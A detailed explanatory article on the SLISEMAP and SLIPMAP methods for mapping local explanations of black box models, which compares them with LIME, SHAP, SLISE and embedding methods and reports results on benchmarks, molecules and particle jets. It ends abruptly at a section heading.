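# SLISEMAP: mapping the local explanations of a black box model in two dimensions

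## Local explanations, global explanations and maps of data

SLISEMAP is a method for explaining black box models, which are trained models or simulators that turn inputs into outputs in ways too complex to follow. It fits a small, readable model around every item in a dataset and places the items on a plane so that neighbours share nearly the same small model. Anton Björklund, Jarmo Mäkelä and Kai Puolamäki of the University of Helsinki introduced it in *SLISEMAP*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2022 and in the journal *Machine Learning* that November, with open-source code. Puolamäki leads the university's Exploratory Data Analysis group. According to the university's *Exploratory Data Analysis* page, one of the group's main motivations is the natural world, both measured and simulated, and it aims to help scientists understand their data and build better models of nature.

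### One simple model or many

Some models, such as linear regression, need no explaining. A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficient shows how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit. A neural network or a forest of 500 decision trees can't be read this way. A common remedy is to fit a readable model to the black box model's predictions and read that instead. The first difficulty is deciding how much of the data the readable model should cover.

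Suppose a black box model predicts a building's daily energy use from the outdoor temperature t. Its users don't know that it computes |t − 18|, adding a kilowatt-hour of heating for each degree below 18 and a kilowatt-hour of cooling for each degree above. Here are its predictions for five days.

| Day | Temperature (°C) | Predicted energy use (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 5 |
| C | 18 | 0 |
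| D | 23 | 5 |
| E | 28 | 10 |

The straight line that best fits all five predictions is flat, at 6 kWh. This line is a global explanation, which describes how the black box model behaves over the whole dataset. It is easy to read but badly wrong, because a reader would conclude from it that temperature makes no difference.

A line fitted only around day A, 18 − t, matches the black box model exactly on day A, and also on B and C. This line is a local explanation, an account of how the black box model treats one item or a small group. It shows that on cold days the model predicts one kilowatt-hour less for each extra degree. On day E the line gives −10 kWh, while the black box model gives 10 kWh.

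Björklund and colleagues start from this dilemma. They argue that no simple model can reproduce the whole of a sufficiently complex one with reasonable accuracy, while an explanation that is good for one item may be useless for another. The example hints at a way out, because two lines, 18 − t and t − 18, explain the invented model completely when combined with a note of which days each applies to. Björklund and colleagues make a similar claim about real models, that the local models and the map together form a global explanation. Such an explanation has to include where each local model applies, which a collection of local models alone doesn't show.

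### How LIME, SHAP and SLISE explain one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known way to get a local explanation. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the black box model's outputs. LIME first describes the item in yes-or-no parts that a person can understand, such as whether a word is present or a patch of an image is visible. It then makes thousands of variants by switching parts off at random, and gets the black box model's prediction for each. Variants closer to the original get larger weights. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted predictions, and those coefficients are the explanation.

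Such explanations can help people spot a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that being faithful to the model near one item does not make an explanation faithful to the whole model, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. To address this, they propose showing the user a handful of explanations, chosen to cover the important features with little repetition.

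SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the earnings are the gap between this prediction and the average one. Reveal the item's feature values one at a time and note how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's share, its Shapley value φ, is its average change over all possible orders of revealing. The shares always add up to the prediction:

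f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

where φ₀ is the average prediction and M the number of features. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scheme has this property together with two further ones: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model stays the same or grows.

A Shapley value measures what a feature's current value adds to the prediction compared with a typical value, not the slope, which is how the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly. In the energy example, the average prediction is 6 and the prediction on day A is 10, so temperature gets a share of 10 − 6 = 4. It also gets 4 on day E. Both shares are correct, but they are the same even though the building needs heating on one day and cooling on the other.

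LIME and SHAP both depend on artificial data. Few black box models accept an item with missing values, so SHAP fills the unrevealed features with substitutes, usually chosen as if the features were independent. This can produce an item that could not exist. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) give an example from particle physics in *Explaining any black box model using real data*. A jet is the spray of particles that a quark or a gluon leaves in a detector, and their black box model classifies jets by which of the two produced them. Randomly changing a jet's measurements may create a jet that violates conservation of energy. The model was trained only on jets that obey the laws of physics, so its output for an impossible jet is more or less arbitrary, and so is an explanation fitted to such outputs.

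They also give a more general argument. Suppose all the real data lie on two separate lines, and two black box models agree on every item there but draw the boundary between classes differently in the empty space. The models are equivalent on real data, but a method that samples the empty space will explain them differently, and may credit a variable that plays no part in sorting the real items. They grant that such an explanation is accurate about the model, which seems right and limits the objection. It matters to a physicist who hopes to learn something about jets, but not to an engineer who is worried about strange inputs and so wants to know what the model does in the empty space.

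SLISE, which that paper presents in full and Björklund, Puolamäki and others first described in 2019, uses real data instead of artificial items. It looks for the largest subset of the data that one sparse linear model can fit while passing exactly through the item to be explained. The user sets an error tolerance ε. In a dataset of n items, each item with an error r within ε adds r²/n − ε² to the quantity that SLISE minimises, and every other item adds zero. Because r²/n is tiny compared with ε², bringing one more item within the tolerance lowers the total far more than improving the fit to those already there. A penalty on the size of the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known), so SLISE starts with a smooth, easier version of the problem and brings it closer to the original in steps.

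Applied to day A with a small tolerance, SLISE would return the line 18 − t and the subset A, B, C. The subset is useful in itself because it lists where the explanation holds. The drawback is that the explanation depends on the dataset. Björklund and colleagues explained why a neural network classified a handwritten digit as a 2, once using data with all ten digits and once using only 2s and 3s, and the important pixels changed. They present this as an advantage because the user can choose the comparison, but it means that a SLISE explanation describes the model and the data jointly.

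Day C has two equally good explanations, because both lines pass through it and each fits three days. SLISE, like LIME and SHAP, returns only one. Explaining every item in turn also doesn't show which explanations resemble each other. The SLISEMAP paper describes its method as a global extension of SLISE. Like SLISE, it learns only from real items, but it fits all the local models at once and arranges them on a map.

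### Maps of data and maps of explanations

Maps of data are much older than SLISEMAP. Each item in a dataset with 50 columns is a point in 50 dimensions. Dimensionality reduction gives every item a position in two or three dimensions so that people can see the data, and these positions together are called an embedding. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes an embedding by projecting the points onto a plane. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots the items along those two.

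A flat projection tends to keep very different items apart, but often fails to keep very similar ones together when the data lie on a curved surface. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, which prioritises keeping neighbours close. It gives each pair of items a probability of being neighbours, which falls with distance along a bell curve. It computes similar probabilities from the positions on the map, then moves the points to make the two sets match as closely as possible. The map's probabilities use a curve with a much longer tail because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. The long tail allows moderately distant items to be placed well apart, so closeness on a t-SNE map is much more informative than large distances.

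PCA and standard t-SNE use only the inputs, so their maps stay the same when the black box model is replaced and can't show how either model uses the inputs. Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with 99 items whose four columns are random noise, and a black box model that returns the largest of the first three columns. PCA produces a shapeless cloud, which represents the inputs accurately. SLISEMAP produces three clusters, one for each column that can be the largest, and the local model in each cluster returns that column. The fourth column, which the black box model doesn't use, has no visible effect on the SLISEMAP map.

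Colouring the PCA map by prediction would not have revealed the three clusters, since the predictions have the same distribution in each. Days A and E would also have had the same colour, although one prediction comes from heating and the other from cooling.

Other researchers have also combined maps with local explanations, though often to answer a different question. In *Globally local and fast explanations of t-SNE-like nonlinear embeddings* (2022), Lambert, Marion and colleagues start with a finished map, divide it into regions, and fit sparse linear models in each region to predict an item's position from its features. On a map of red wines, for instance, free sulfur dioxide accounted for much of the vertical spread near the top. The method explains a wine's position on the map rather than a black box model's prediction about the wine.

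SLISEMAP searches for the embedding and the local models together, so that each item's local model also works for the items around it in the embedding. Björklund and colleagues mention an earlier tool that draws an ordinary t-SNE map and lets the user inspect LIME's explanation for any point, but in that tool the explanations don't affect the points' positions.

### Fidelity loss and coverage

Comparing such methods requires at least two measures. Both use a target, which is the value the local models are meant to reproduce. The target is the black box model's prediction or, if there is no black box model, the observed label.

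Fidelity loss is the error of each item's local model on that same item, averaged over all items. The papers call it "fidelity", which is confusing because lower is better. For numerical targets, the error is the squared difference. Coverage is the share of all items that a local model predicts within a set error, averaged over the local models. Higher coverage is better.

Three ways of explaining the five days show why neither measure is enough. The first gives days A, B and C the line 18 − t and days D and E the line t − 18. The second gives each day a flat line at its own target, so day A's model always predicts 10 and day B's predicts 5. The third gives every day the global line at 6 kWh.

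| Local models | Fidelity loss | Coverage, error under 2 kWh | Coverage, error under 5 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sloping lines | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A separate flat line for each day | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One flat line for all days | 14 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The separate flat lines have a perfect fidelity loss but explain nothing, since each only repeats a prediction, and this shows in their low coverage. The single flat line has the best coverage in the table once the permitted error is large enough, but its fidelity loss of 14 shows that it matches the predictions poorly.

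A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Björklund and colleagues usually set the threshold so that a single global model covers 30 per cent of the items, which gives a fixed baseline for comparisons within each dataset. The SLISE paper instead counts any prediction within 0.1 of the black box model's as covered, so coverage figures from the two papers are not comparable.

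Neither measure depends on where the items lie on the map, but neighbour coverage does, because it counts only an item's nearest neighbours in the embedding. Suppose a map puts A, B and C in one clump and D and E in a distant one, and each item has its own sloping line as before. Each item's line then predicts its nearest neighbour exactly, so neighbour coverage, counting one neighbour each, is 1. If B and D swap places on the map and every item keeps its line, fidelity loss is still 0 and coverage is still 0.6. But B and E are now each other's nearest neighbours. B's line misses E by 20 kWh and E's line misses B by 10, so neighbour coverage drops to 0.6 at best.

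## How SLISEMAP and SLIPMAP build the map

Swapping two days on the map left fidelity loss and coverage unchanged, so optimising only those two measures would not favour maps that put similar days side by side. SLISEMAP instead minimises one quantity that depends on both the positions and the local models.

SLISEMAP takes a table of n items with m features each, plus a target for every item, and finds a position z_i and a local model g_i for each item i. With 1,000 items, 11 features, a two-dimensional map and linear regressions as local models, it has to find 14,000 numbers, because each item needs two coordinates, eleven coefficients and an intercept.

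### One loss for positions and models

SLISEMAP takes the straight-line distance D_ij between items i and j on the map and turns it into a weight:

W_ij = exp(−D_ij) / Σ_k exp(−D_ik)

The denominator makes the weights in each local model add up to one. Suppose an item has only two others on its map, one unit and three units away. The exponentials are 1 for the item itself, 0.37 for the nearer one and 0.05 for the farther one, so their weights in the item's local model are 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. These weights are the item's soft neighbourhood. It is soft because every item has some weight in every local model, although the weight quickly becomes negligible with distance.

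Next comes L_ij, the error of item i's local model on item j. In regression this is the squared difference between g_i(x_j) and the target y_j. SLISEMAP multiplies each error by its weight, adds up all n² pairs and adds a penalty on the coefficients b_ik:

Loss = Σ_i Σ_j W_ij L_ij + λ Σ_i Σ_k |b_ik|

Changing a local model's coefficients so that it fits its neighbours better makes the first sum smaller, and so can moving the items. If item i's model fits item j badly, moving them apart shifts weight from j to items that the model fits well. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025), a follow-up that reduces many local explanations to a few, describes this as attraction between items with similar local explanations and repulsion between the others. These forces come entirely from multiplying weights by errors, as the loss has no separate term for them.

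The second sum is the Lasso penalty, whose strength λ the user sets. Like the penalty in SLISE, it keeps unhelpful coefficients at zero. It also stabilises a local model whose neighbourhood has too few items to determine its coefficients. Björklund and colleagues first rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one, so the penalty applies equally to all of them. *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* (2023) adds a ridge penalty on the squared coefficients, which tends to spread the effect over correlated features where Lasso would pick one.

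For classification the local models are logistic regressions, which give each class a probability. The error is then the squared Hellinger distance between the target probabilities p and the local model's probabilities q:

L = 1 − Σ_c √(p_c q_c)

With two classes, if the black box model gives the first class 90 per cent and the local model gives it 50 per cent, the error is 0.11. If the local model gives it 10 per cent, the error is 0.4. The error never exceeds 1, whereas the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit. Björklund and colleagues preferred the Hellinger distance because it is numerically more stable.

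They also offer a shortcut for explaining a black box model with two classes: converting each predicted probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting ordinary linear regressions. This changes which errors count as large. A local model that gives 99 per cent where the black box model gives 99.9 is off by 2.3 on the log-odds scale, while one that gives 50 per cent instead of 60 is off by only 0.4. The shortcut therefore gives a lot of weight to reproducing how certain the black box model is about easy items.

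### Why the toy data form three clusters

In the toy example from the previous section, each of the 99 items has four random inputs, and the black box model returns the largest of the first three. For items whose first input is the largest of these three, the local model g(x) = x₁ reproduces the black box output exactly. For the other items, its error is the gap between the first input and the largest of the three. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the square of this gap averages 2.4. The loss is therefore lower when the items with a dominant first input are close together on the map and away from the rest. The same is true for the second and third inputs, so the items form three clusters.

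The best single linear model for all 99 items is close to (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 + 0.85 and fits moderately well, with an average squared error of about 0.23. But it would make the black box model look as if it averages its inputs, when the black box uses only one input for each item.

The local models ignore the fourth input because any nonzero coefficient on it would prevent an exact fit. Björklund and colleagues used ordinary least squares for this example, so the Lasso penalty wasn't needed to remove the input. Two items that differ only in the fourth input therefore have the same errors under every local model, and no term in the loss separates them on the map.

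### What the radius does

The loss as written has a trivial solution. If the items are far enough apart, nearly all the weight in each local model falls on its own item, and a flat line at that item's target brings the error to zero. The result is the set of separate flat lines from the energy example, which fit perfectly and explain nothing. SLISEMAP rules this out by fixing the radius of the embedding, which is the root mean square distance of the items from the origin:

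radius = √( (1/n) Σ_i |z_i|² )

The toy data show how much depends on this number. Put 33 items on each corner of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Every item is then one radius r from the centre, the corners are √3 · r apart, and the share of a local model's weight that falls outside its own cluster is

2 exp(−√3 r) / (1 + 2 exp(−√3 r))

If each cluster keeps its exact one-input model, the loss per item is that share times 2.4, the average squared error on items from the other clusters.

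| Radius | Distance between clusters | Weight outside own cluster | Loss per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 26% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.9% | 0.14 |
| 3.5 | 6.1 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

At radius 1, the three correct models do worse than the single linear model, whose loss is 0.23. Too much of each model's weight lies on items it can't explain, so minimising the loss pulls all the models towards a compromise. This is underfitting. As the radius shrinks to zero, the local models all become the same global model. At radius 3.5, the clusters hardly interfere with one another.

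A very large radius causes the opposite problem. A map of radius 35 has room for 99 items on an even grid about nine units apart, and each item would then have more than 99.9 per cent of the weight in its own local model. This would do little harm with the toy data, because three exact models exist. With noisy data, though, smaller clusters can always fit the noise of their few members more closely, so the map breaks into fragments and the local models overfit.

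To choose the radius, Björklund and colleagues measured each local model's error on a growing share of its nearest neighbours. With a good radius, the error starts near zero at the item itself and stays low as the neighbourhood widens. Values from three to four worked well on all their datasets, and they made 3.5 the default. The same value also worked well for embeddings with more than two dimensions. In their tests, adding dimensions lowered the loss only slightly, and only for some datasets, although it should help when there are more than three clusters, since at most three can all be equally far apart on a plane.

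Positions on the map affect the loss only through the distances between points, so rotating the whole map doesn't change the loss. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning of their own. Readers can interpret which items lie close together, but not whether an item is on the left or the right.

### Searching for a good arrangement

SLISEMAP starts from the PCA map of the inputs, scaled to the chosen radius, and fits the local models with the positions fixed. It then alternates between two steps until the loss stops improving.

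One step uses L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the loss and estimates its curvature from recent slopes. It adjusts all positions and coefficients at once. The algorithm rescales the positions to the chosen radius each time it computes the loss, so the constraint always holds.

L-BFGS alone easily gets stuck. The PCA map of the toy data mixes the three kinds of items, and an item may have to cross a region of badly fitting models to reach others of its kind. The slope barely moves an item toward a cluster six units away, because that cluster has almost no weight in the item's local model.

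The other step, which Björklund and colleagues call "escape", lets items jump. For each item, the algorithm computes the error of every local model on that item. It then averages these errors over each soft neighbourhood on the map, using the weights W, and finds the neighbourhood with the lowest average. The item takes the position and local model at the centre of that neighbourhood. Averaging makes an item less likely to jump to a lone model that matches its target by luck.

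The method's developers tested the escape step on synthetic data with a known right answer. They generated 400 items with 15 features each, split them into three groups, and gave each group its own random linear rule for the target. The groups overlap heavily in the inputs, so they differ almost only in their rules. Cluster purity is the share of an item's nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its true group. A random map would score about a third.

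| | Without escape | With escape |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 495 | 58 |
| Cluster purity | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Running time (seconds) | 2.8 | 12 |

The escape step made SLISEMAP take about four times as long to run, but let it recover most of the structure. Without the step, SLISEMAP barely improved on a random map.

Results on real data were more mixed. On simulated particle collisions from the Higgs dataset, with the true labels as targets, the step cut the loss from 219 to 55. On air quality measurements, it cut the loss only from 7.38 to 7.29, well within the variation between runs, and took six times as long. The step seems to matter most when the PCA map is a poor guide to the local models. Users can't know beforehand whether this is the case, so leaving the step on is sensible.

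The algorithm is available in Python as the slisemap library, which Björklund and colleagues publish under the permissive MIT licence. It builds on PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, so it can run on a graphics processor, which is slower for very small datasets but much faster for larger ones. The user passes in the features and targets, sets a radius and a Lasso strength, and calls an optimise function. The library can also tune these settings automatically.

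### The cost of comparing every pair

Each evaluation of the loss applies n local models to n items, so the work for linear regression with m features grows with n²m. For classification, the work is also proportional to the number of classes. A thousand items make a million pairs. Covertype, a dataset of forest plots that Björklund and colleagues used, has 581,011 items, which would make 338 billion pairs. Storing one weight per pair at four bytes each would take more than a terabyte, and L-BFGS has to evaluate the loss many times.

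Their remedy is to build the map from a random sample and add other items afterwards. For each new item, the algorithm uses the escape step to find a promising neighbourhood, then optimises the item's position and local model while keeping everything else fixed. With a sample of fixed size, the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of items added. They also point out that a picture can't show more items than it has pixels, so an exact map of a huge dataset would add little.

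To find out how large the sample must be, they set aside 1,000 items from each of the large datasets, built maps from increasingly large samples of the rest, then added the unseen items. They repeated this ten times per dataset. When the sample was too small, the local models overfitted, and the fidelity loss was clearly higher for the unseen items than for the sampled ones. For most of the datasets, a couple of hundred items were enough to nearly close this gap. However, a random sample of a few hundred items can easily miss a rare group that follows its own rule.

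Adding an item in this way requires its target, because the escape step compares the local models' outputs with it. If there is a black box model, the user can query it for a prediction to use as the target, and SLISEMAP can then place the item and explain the prediction. If the targets are observed labels, SLISEMAP can't place a new item without a label, so it can't be used to predict that label.

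The unseen items in the experiment had low fidelity loss partly because the algorithm used their targets to choose their neighbourhoods and fit their local models. The result shows that the sampled map has a suitable place for most items, but not that anyone could find that place from the inputs alone.

### SLIPMAP replaces the items' own models with prototypes

Björklund, Puolamäki and Lauri Seppäläinen presented a successor, SLIPMAP, at the IDA 2024 conference in Stockholm, where it won the best paper award. SLISEMAP scales poorly, can't make predictions and tends to find patterns in noise. In a University of Helsinki news item, Seppäläinen says that SLIPMAP is considerably faster, works better with noisy data and can also make predictions.

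SLIPMAP's main change is to replace the items' individual local models with a fixed number p of prototypes, each of which is a place on the map with a local model attached. Seppäläinen and colleagues explain in an appendix to *EXPLAINREDUCE* that p is usually much smaller than the number of items, and that each training item goes to one of the p local models.

The loss then needs only n × p comparisons. With 10,000 items and 50 prototypes, for example, that makes 500,000 pairs instead of 100 million. Doubling the number of items doubles the work in SLIPMAP but quadruples it in SLISEMAP. SLIPMAP's memory use also grows linearly, according to Björklund and colleagues' documentation for the slisemap library, which includes both methods. Switching between them takes little more than changing the class name and adjusting the radius, which the usage example sets to 3.5 for SLISEMAP and 2.0 for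 SLIPMAP.

Separating models from items also raises a question about the weights. In the SLISEMAP formula, the weights in each local model add up to one. If prototypes used that formula, an item far from all of them would have almost no weight in any local model, and its errors would vanish from the loss. This can't happen in SLISEMAP, where every item sits exactly at the position of its own model. The appendix to *EXPLAINREDUCE* gives a formula with a different denominator:

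W_ij = exp(−D_ij) / Σ_k exp(−D_kj)

Here i stands for a local model and j for an item, and the sum runs over the models. Each item's weights now add up to one, so every item counts equally wherever it lies.

Predicting the target of a new item requires choosing a local model from the item's inputs alone. One way is to find the training item with the most similar inputs and use its local model. This would also work with SLISEMAP, but the chosen model would have been fitted with the most weight on a single item, including that item's noise. A prototype's model in SLIPMAP is not centred on any one item, which probably helps with both prediction and noise.

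Noise is a more serious problem for these maps than for ordinary regression, because an item's target value affects its position on the map. Suppose the targets are random, half of them 0 and half 1, with no relation to the inputs. A single model that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. SLISEMAP can fit the targets far better by putting all the zeros in one cluster and all the ones in another, each with its own constant model. At radius 3.5 the loss per item falls below 0.001, and the map shows two distinct clusters that reflect only noise. A deterministic black box model doesn't add random noise to its predictions, so the risk is greatest when the targets are observed labels.

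Having fewer local models doesn't remove this danger, since two prototypes are enough to separate the zeros from the ones. One way to detect it is to test the map's predictions on new items. If an item's coin flip is unknown, its cluster can't be determined from its inputs, so the predictions would be right only half the time.

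## Results on benchmarks, molecules and particle collisions

SLISEMAP can draw tidy clusters from pure noise, so a good-looking map does not prove that it works. Björklund and colleagues tested it on a synthetic dataset and six real ones: Boston house prices, air quality measurements, spam emails, simulated particle collisions, forest plots and handwritten digits. They usually sampled 1,000 items from each large dataset, and ran every experiment ten times. They used most datasets twice, once with the observed labels as targets and once with the predictions of a black box model, such as a random forest.

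### Other maps with local models added

They first tested whether it helps to search for the positions and the local models together. For comparison, they mapped the same items with ten other methods, including PCA, t-SNE and the newer, related UMAP, then kept those positions fixed and fitted local models to them with SLISEMAP's loss. For neighbour coverage, they counted the nearest 20 per cent of the items on each map as an item's neighbours.

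The black box model for the spam data was a random forest that classifies emails by 57 features, mostly word frequencies. SLISEMAP's neighbour coverage was 0.91, so on average a local model predicted 91 per cent of its item's neighbours within the permitted error. The next best method, spectral embedding, reached 0.41, while t-SNE reached 0.39 and PCA 0.36. A single global model covers 30 per cent of the items by construction, so local models fitted to the other methods' maps did only slightly better than one model for all the data. SLISEMAP took 173 seconds, about ten times as long as spectral embedding.

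A supervised version of UMAP, one of the ten methods compared with SLISEMAP, also uses the targets, but it scored only 0.31. It tends to group items with similar targets, but similar predictions can come from different rules, as they did for the heating and cooling days in the energy example.

Neighbour coverage favours SLISEMAP because it is the only one of these methods that arranges items by whether they can share a local model. Cluster purity on the synthetic data with three known rules is a more independent test. SLISEMAP scored 0.92 on it, and no other method exceeded 0.40. SLISEMAP was less reliable on smaller samples. With 200 items and ten features, its purity averaged 0.74 and varied widely between runs.

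### Other local explanations

Björklund and colleagues then compared SLISEMAP's local models with those of LIME, SHAP and SLISE, and with one global model. LIME normally turns continuous features into yes-or-no ones, such as whether a value lies in the top quarter, so they also ran it without this step. Errors on the spam data are on the log-odds scale, so some fidelity losses are well above one.

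| Method | Air quality: fidelity loss | Coverage | Seconds | Spam: fidelity loss | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLISEMAP | 0.00 | 0.27 | 111 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 278 |
| SLISE | 0.00 | 0.35 | 806 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 607 |
| SHAP | 0.01 | 0.08 | 438 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1,927 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3,787 | 3.08 | 0.20 | 4,483 |
| LIME, continuous features | 0.09 | 0.26 | 79 | 9.56 | 0.09 | 206 |
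| One global model | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

SLISEMAP's local models match the black box model far better than the global model does. SLISE and SHAP are designed to fit the explained item exactly, so their near-zero losses are expected. LIME doesn't have this constraint, and it did no better than the global model on these datasets.

SLISE had the highest coverage on both datasets, by a wide margin on spam. Coverage is close to what SLISE optimises, especially because the researchers set its error tolerance equal to the coverage threshold. SLISEMAP covered fewer items than even the global model. Björklund and colleagues say it covers less than SLISE because its map leaves each local model less freedom. SLISE is the better choice for finding the most widely valid explanation of a single email.

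SHAP's low coverage is harder to interpret. Shapley values are not slopes, and Lundberg and Lee did not design them for predicting other items.

Björklund and colleagues applied SLISEMAP to a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, using 5,000 images from the MNIST dataset. Each local model was a logistic regression with one coefficient per pixel, so they could draw it as an image. The map has four clusters. The local models at the bottom right identify a 3 mainly by its lower curve, while those on the left use dark pixels below the centre. Björklund and colleagues conclude that about four linear models explain the classification of all the digits reasonably well. The coefficients of single pixels are meaningful here because MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, but in ordinary photographs they would mean very little.

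### Vapour pressures, jets and orbital energies

Lauri Seppäläinen, Anton Björklund, Vitus Besel and Kai Puolamäki applied the method to scientific data in *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* (*PLOS ONE*, January 2024), making three maps. Because thousands of local models are too many to read individually, they grouped each map's local models into a few clusters by their coefficients and examined the average model in each cluster.

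The first dataset, GeckoQ, contains 31,637 organic molecules found in atmospheric chemistry and had been compiled by Besel. The target was the logarithm of a molecule's saturation vapour pressure, which indicates whether the molecule tends to stay in the gas phase or condense. Molecules with a low vapour pressure help form airborne particles. The black box was a quantum-chemistry calculation, not a trained model. The supplement to *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* lists 15 features: the number of atoms, the number of carbon atoms, and counts of 13 chemical groups such as hydroxyl and ketone.

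The researchers chose seven clusters after looking at the map. The most negative coefficients belonged to hydroxyl, hydroperoxide, carboxylic acid and carbonylperoxyacid groups. All four can form hydrogen bonds, which hold molecules together in a liquid and so lower the vapour pressure. The median vapour pressure was 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ millibars in one cluster and 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ in another, about 2,700 times as high. Carboxylic acid groups were much more common in the low-pressure cluster, as a chemist would expect. A t-SNE map of the same molecules showed no distinct regions of high and low pressure, but t-SNE, unlike SLISEMAP, doesn't use the pressures.

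The second dataset came from simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The target was the probability, estimated by a random forest of 100 trees, that a gluon rather than a quark had produced a jet. On a map of 10,000 jets, the local models in every cluster agreed with the theory of the strong force. Wider jets and jets with more particles looked more like gluon jets. A jet's total momentum usually made no difference, except at high energies, where quarks are more likely.

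The weight of each feature differed between clusters. In the cluster with most of the highest-energy jets, the number of particles and the width had less weight. Both also depend on a jet's energy, so they are less useful for identifying its origin in that group. Another cluster contained many jets that the forest could easily classify as gluon jets from one feature, which measures how momentum is distributed within the jet. The researchers had not known of these subgroups but found them justifiable after analysis. Seppäläinen and colleagues later reduced 500 such explanations to four, which showed similar patterns.

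The third map covered 10,000 of the 133,814 small organic molecules in QM9. The target was the energy of the highest occupied molecular orbital, which indicates how easily a molecule gives up an electron. The map showed a large central cluster surrounded by four others. The number of hydrogen-bond donors mattered less in the central cluster than in the rest. One outer cluster relied on the hybridisation ratio, which reflects how many of the carbon atoms have only single bonds, while in another the penalty had reduced the ratio's coefficient to zero.

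The researchers left out a detailed chemical analysis of this map, so the map can't support the claim that the explanations agree with theory. Its description also changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2023 preprint, the QM9 map had four clusters, and the central one stood out for the importance of triple bonds. The cluster descriptions therefore seem to depend on choices made during the analysis.

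### The scores, and what counts as a neighbour

To compare methods, the four researchers took 5,000 items from each dataset and ran everything without a graphics processor.

| Method | GeckoQ: neighbour coverage | Seconds | Jets: neighbour coverage | Seconds | QM9: neighbour coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLISEMAP | 0.91 | 4,462 | 1.00 | 12,267 | 0.82 | 4,891 |
| PCA | 0.32 | 42 | 0.98 | 204 | 0.35 | 188 |
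| t-SNE | 0.31 | 49 | 0.97 | 153 | 0.36 | 191 |
| UMAP | 0.31 | 177 | 0.93 | 216 | 0.37 | 322 |
| SLISE | 0.29 | 10,354 | 0.83 | 5,370 | 0.39 | 11,119 |
| LIME | – | – | 0.40 | 314 | 0.11 | 331 |
| SHAP | – | – | 0.59 | 2,395 | 0.22 | 7,136 |

LIME and SHAP have no GeckoQ results, presumably because both need a black box model that can make predictions for artificial items. A quantum-chemistry calculation needs an actual molecule, so it can't start from a made-up list of counts.

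SLISEMAP's fidelity loss on GeckoQ was 0.02, against 0.24 for local models fitted to the t-SNE map. But when coverage is measured over all items instead of only neighbours, SLISEMAP's falls to 0.24, below t-SNE's 0.29 and SLISE's 0.32. The researchers attribute this to its more specialised local models. That is fair, but it also means that a SLISEMAP explanation is of little use without the map that shows where it applies.

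The running times are less favourable than in the earlier benchmarks. With 1,000 items, SLISEMAP was faster than SLISE, SHAP and ordinary LIME. With 5,000 items, it took about 15 times as long as LIME on QM9, and on the jets it was also slower than SHAP and SLISE. But with a graphics processor, it could map more than 30,000 items within a couple of minutes.

The map methods scored almost the same on the jet dataset, where even UMAP reached 0.93. The researchers suggest that this dataset is easier to explain. In the preprint, the same comparison gave 0.87 for SLISEMAP and 0.56 for t-SNE, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the experimental settings.

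The comparison with LIME, SHAP and SLISE has a more basic problem, which is that it uses two very different kinds of neighbour. For the map methods, an item's neighbours are the items closest to it on the map. The other three methods make no map, so the researchers used the closest items in the original data, as they openly state. SLISEMAP uses the targets to move items towards local models that fit them, so it has partly selected an item's neighbours for being easy to predict. Neighbour coverage is also nearly the same as SLISEMAP's own loss with a cut-off. The score of 0.91 therefore shows that the optimisation succeeded, but not that SLISEMAP's explanation of a molecule would suit chemically similar molecules better than SLISE's would.

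A fairer test would use the same neighbours for every method. Seppäläinen and colleagues later used such a score, called instability, which is the average error of an item's local model on the item's five nearest neighbours. The neighbours stand in for slight changes to the input. They report that SLISEMAP often gave the most stable explanations. This result supports the method better than the neighbour coverage figures do.

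PCA, t-SNE and UMAP are designed to place molecules with similar features close together, yet on GeckoQ, local models fitted to those maps predicted values for neighbouring molecules barely better than one global model would. One possible reason is that the true groups depend on a few features that such maps blur, as in the toy example with three clusters. Another is that the features don't determine the target. The quantum-chemistry calculation uses a molecule's full structure, while the local models have only 15 counts. Two molecules with identical counts can have their atoms connected differently and so differ in vapour pressure. That difference is noise to a local model, but SLISEMAP can fit it by putting the two molecules in different clusters. Trying to predict the clusters of new molecules from their features alone would help tell these possibilities apart.

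### Three checks for random patterns

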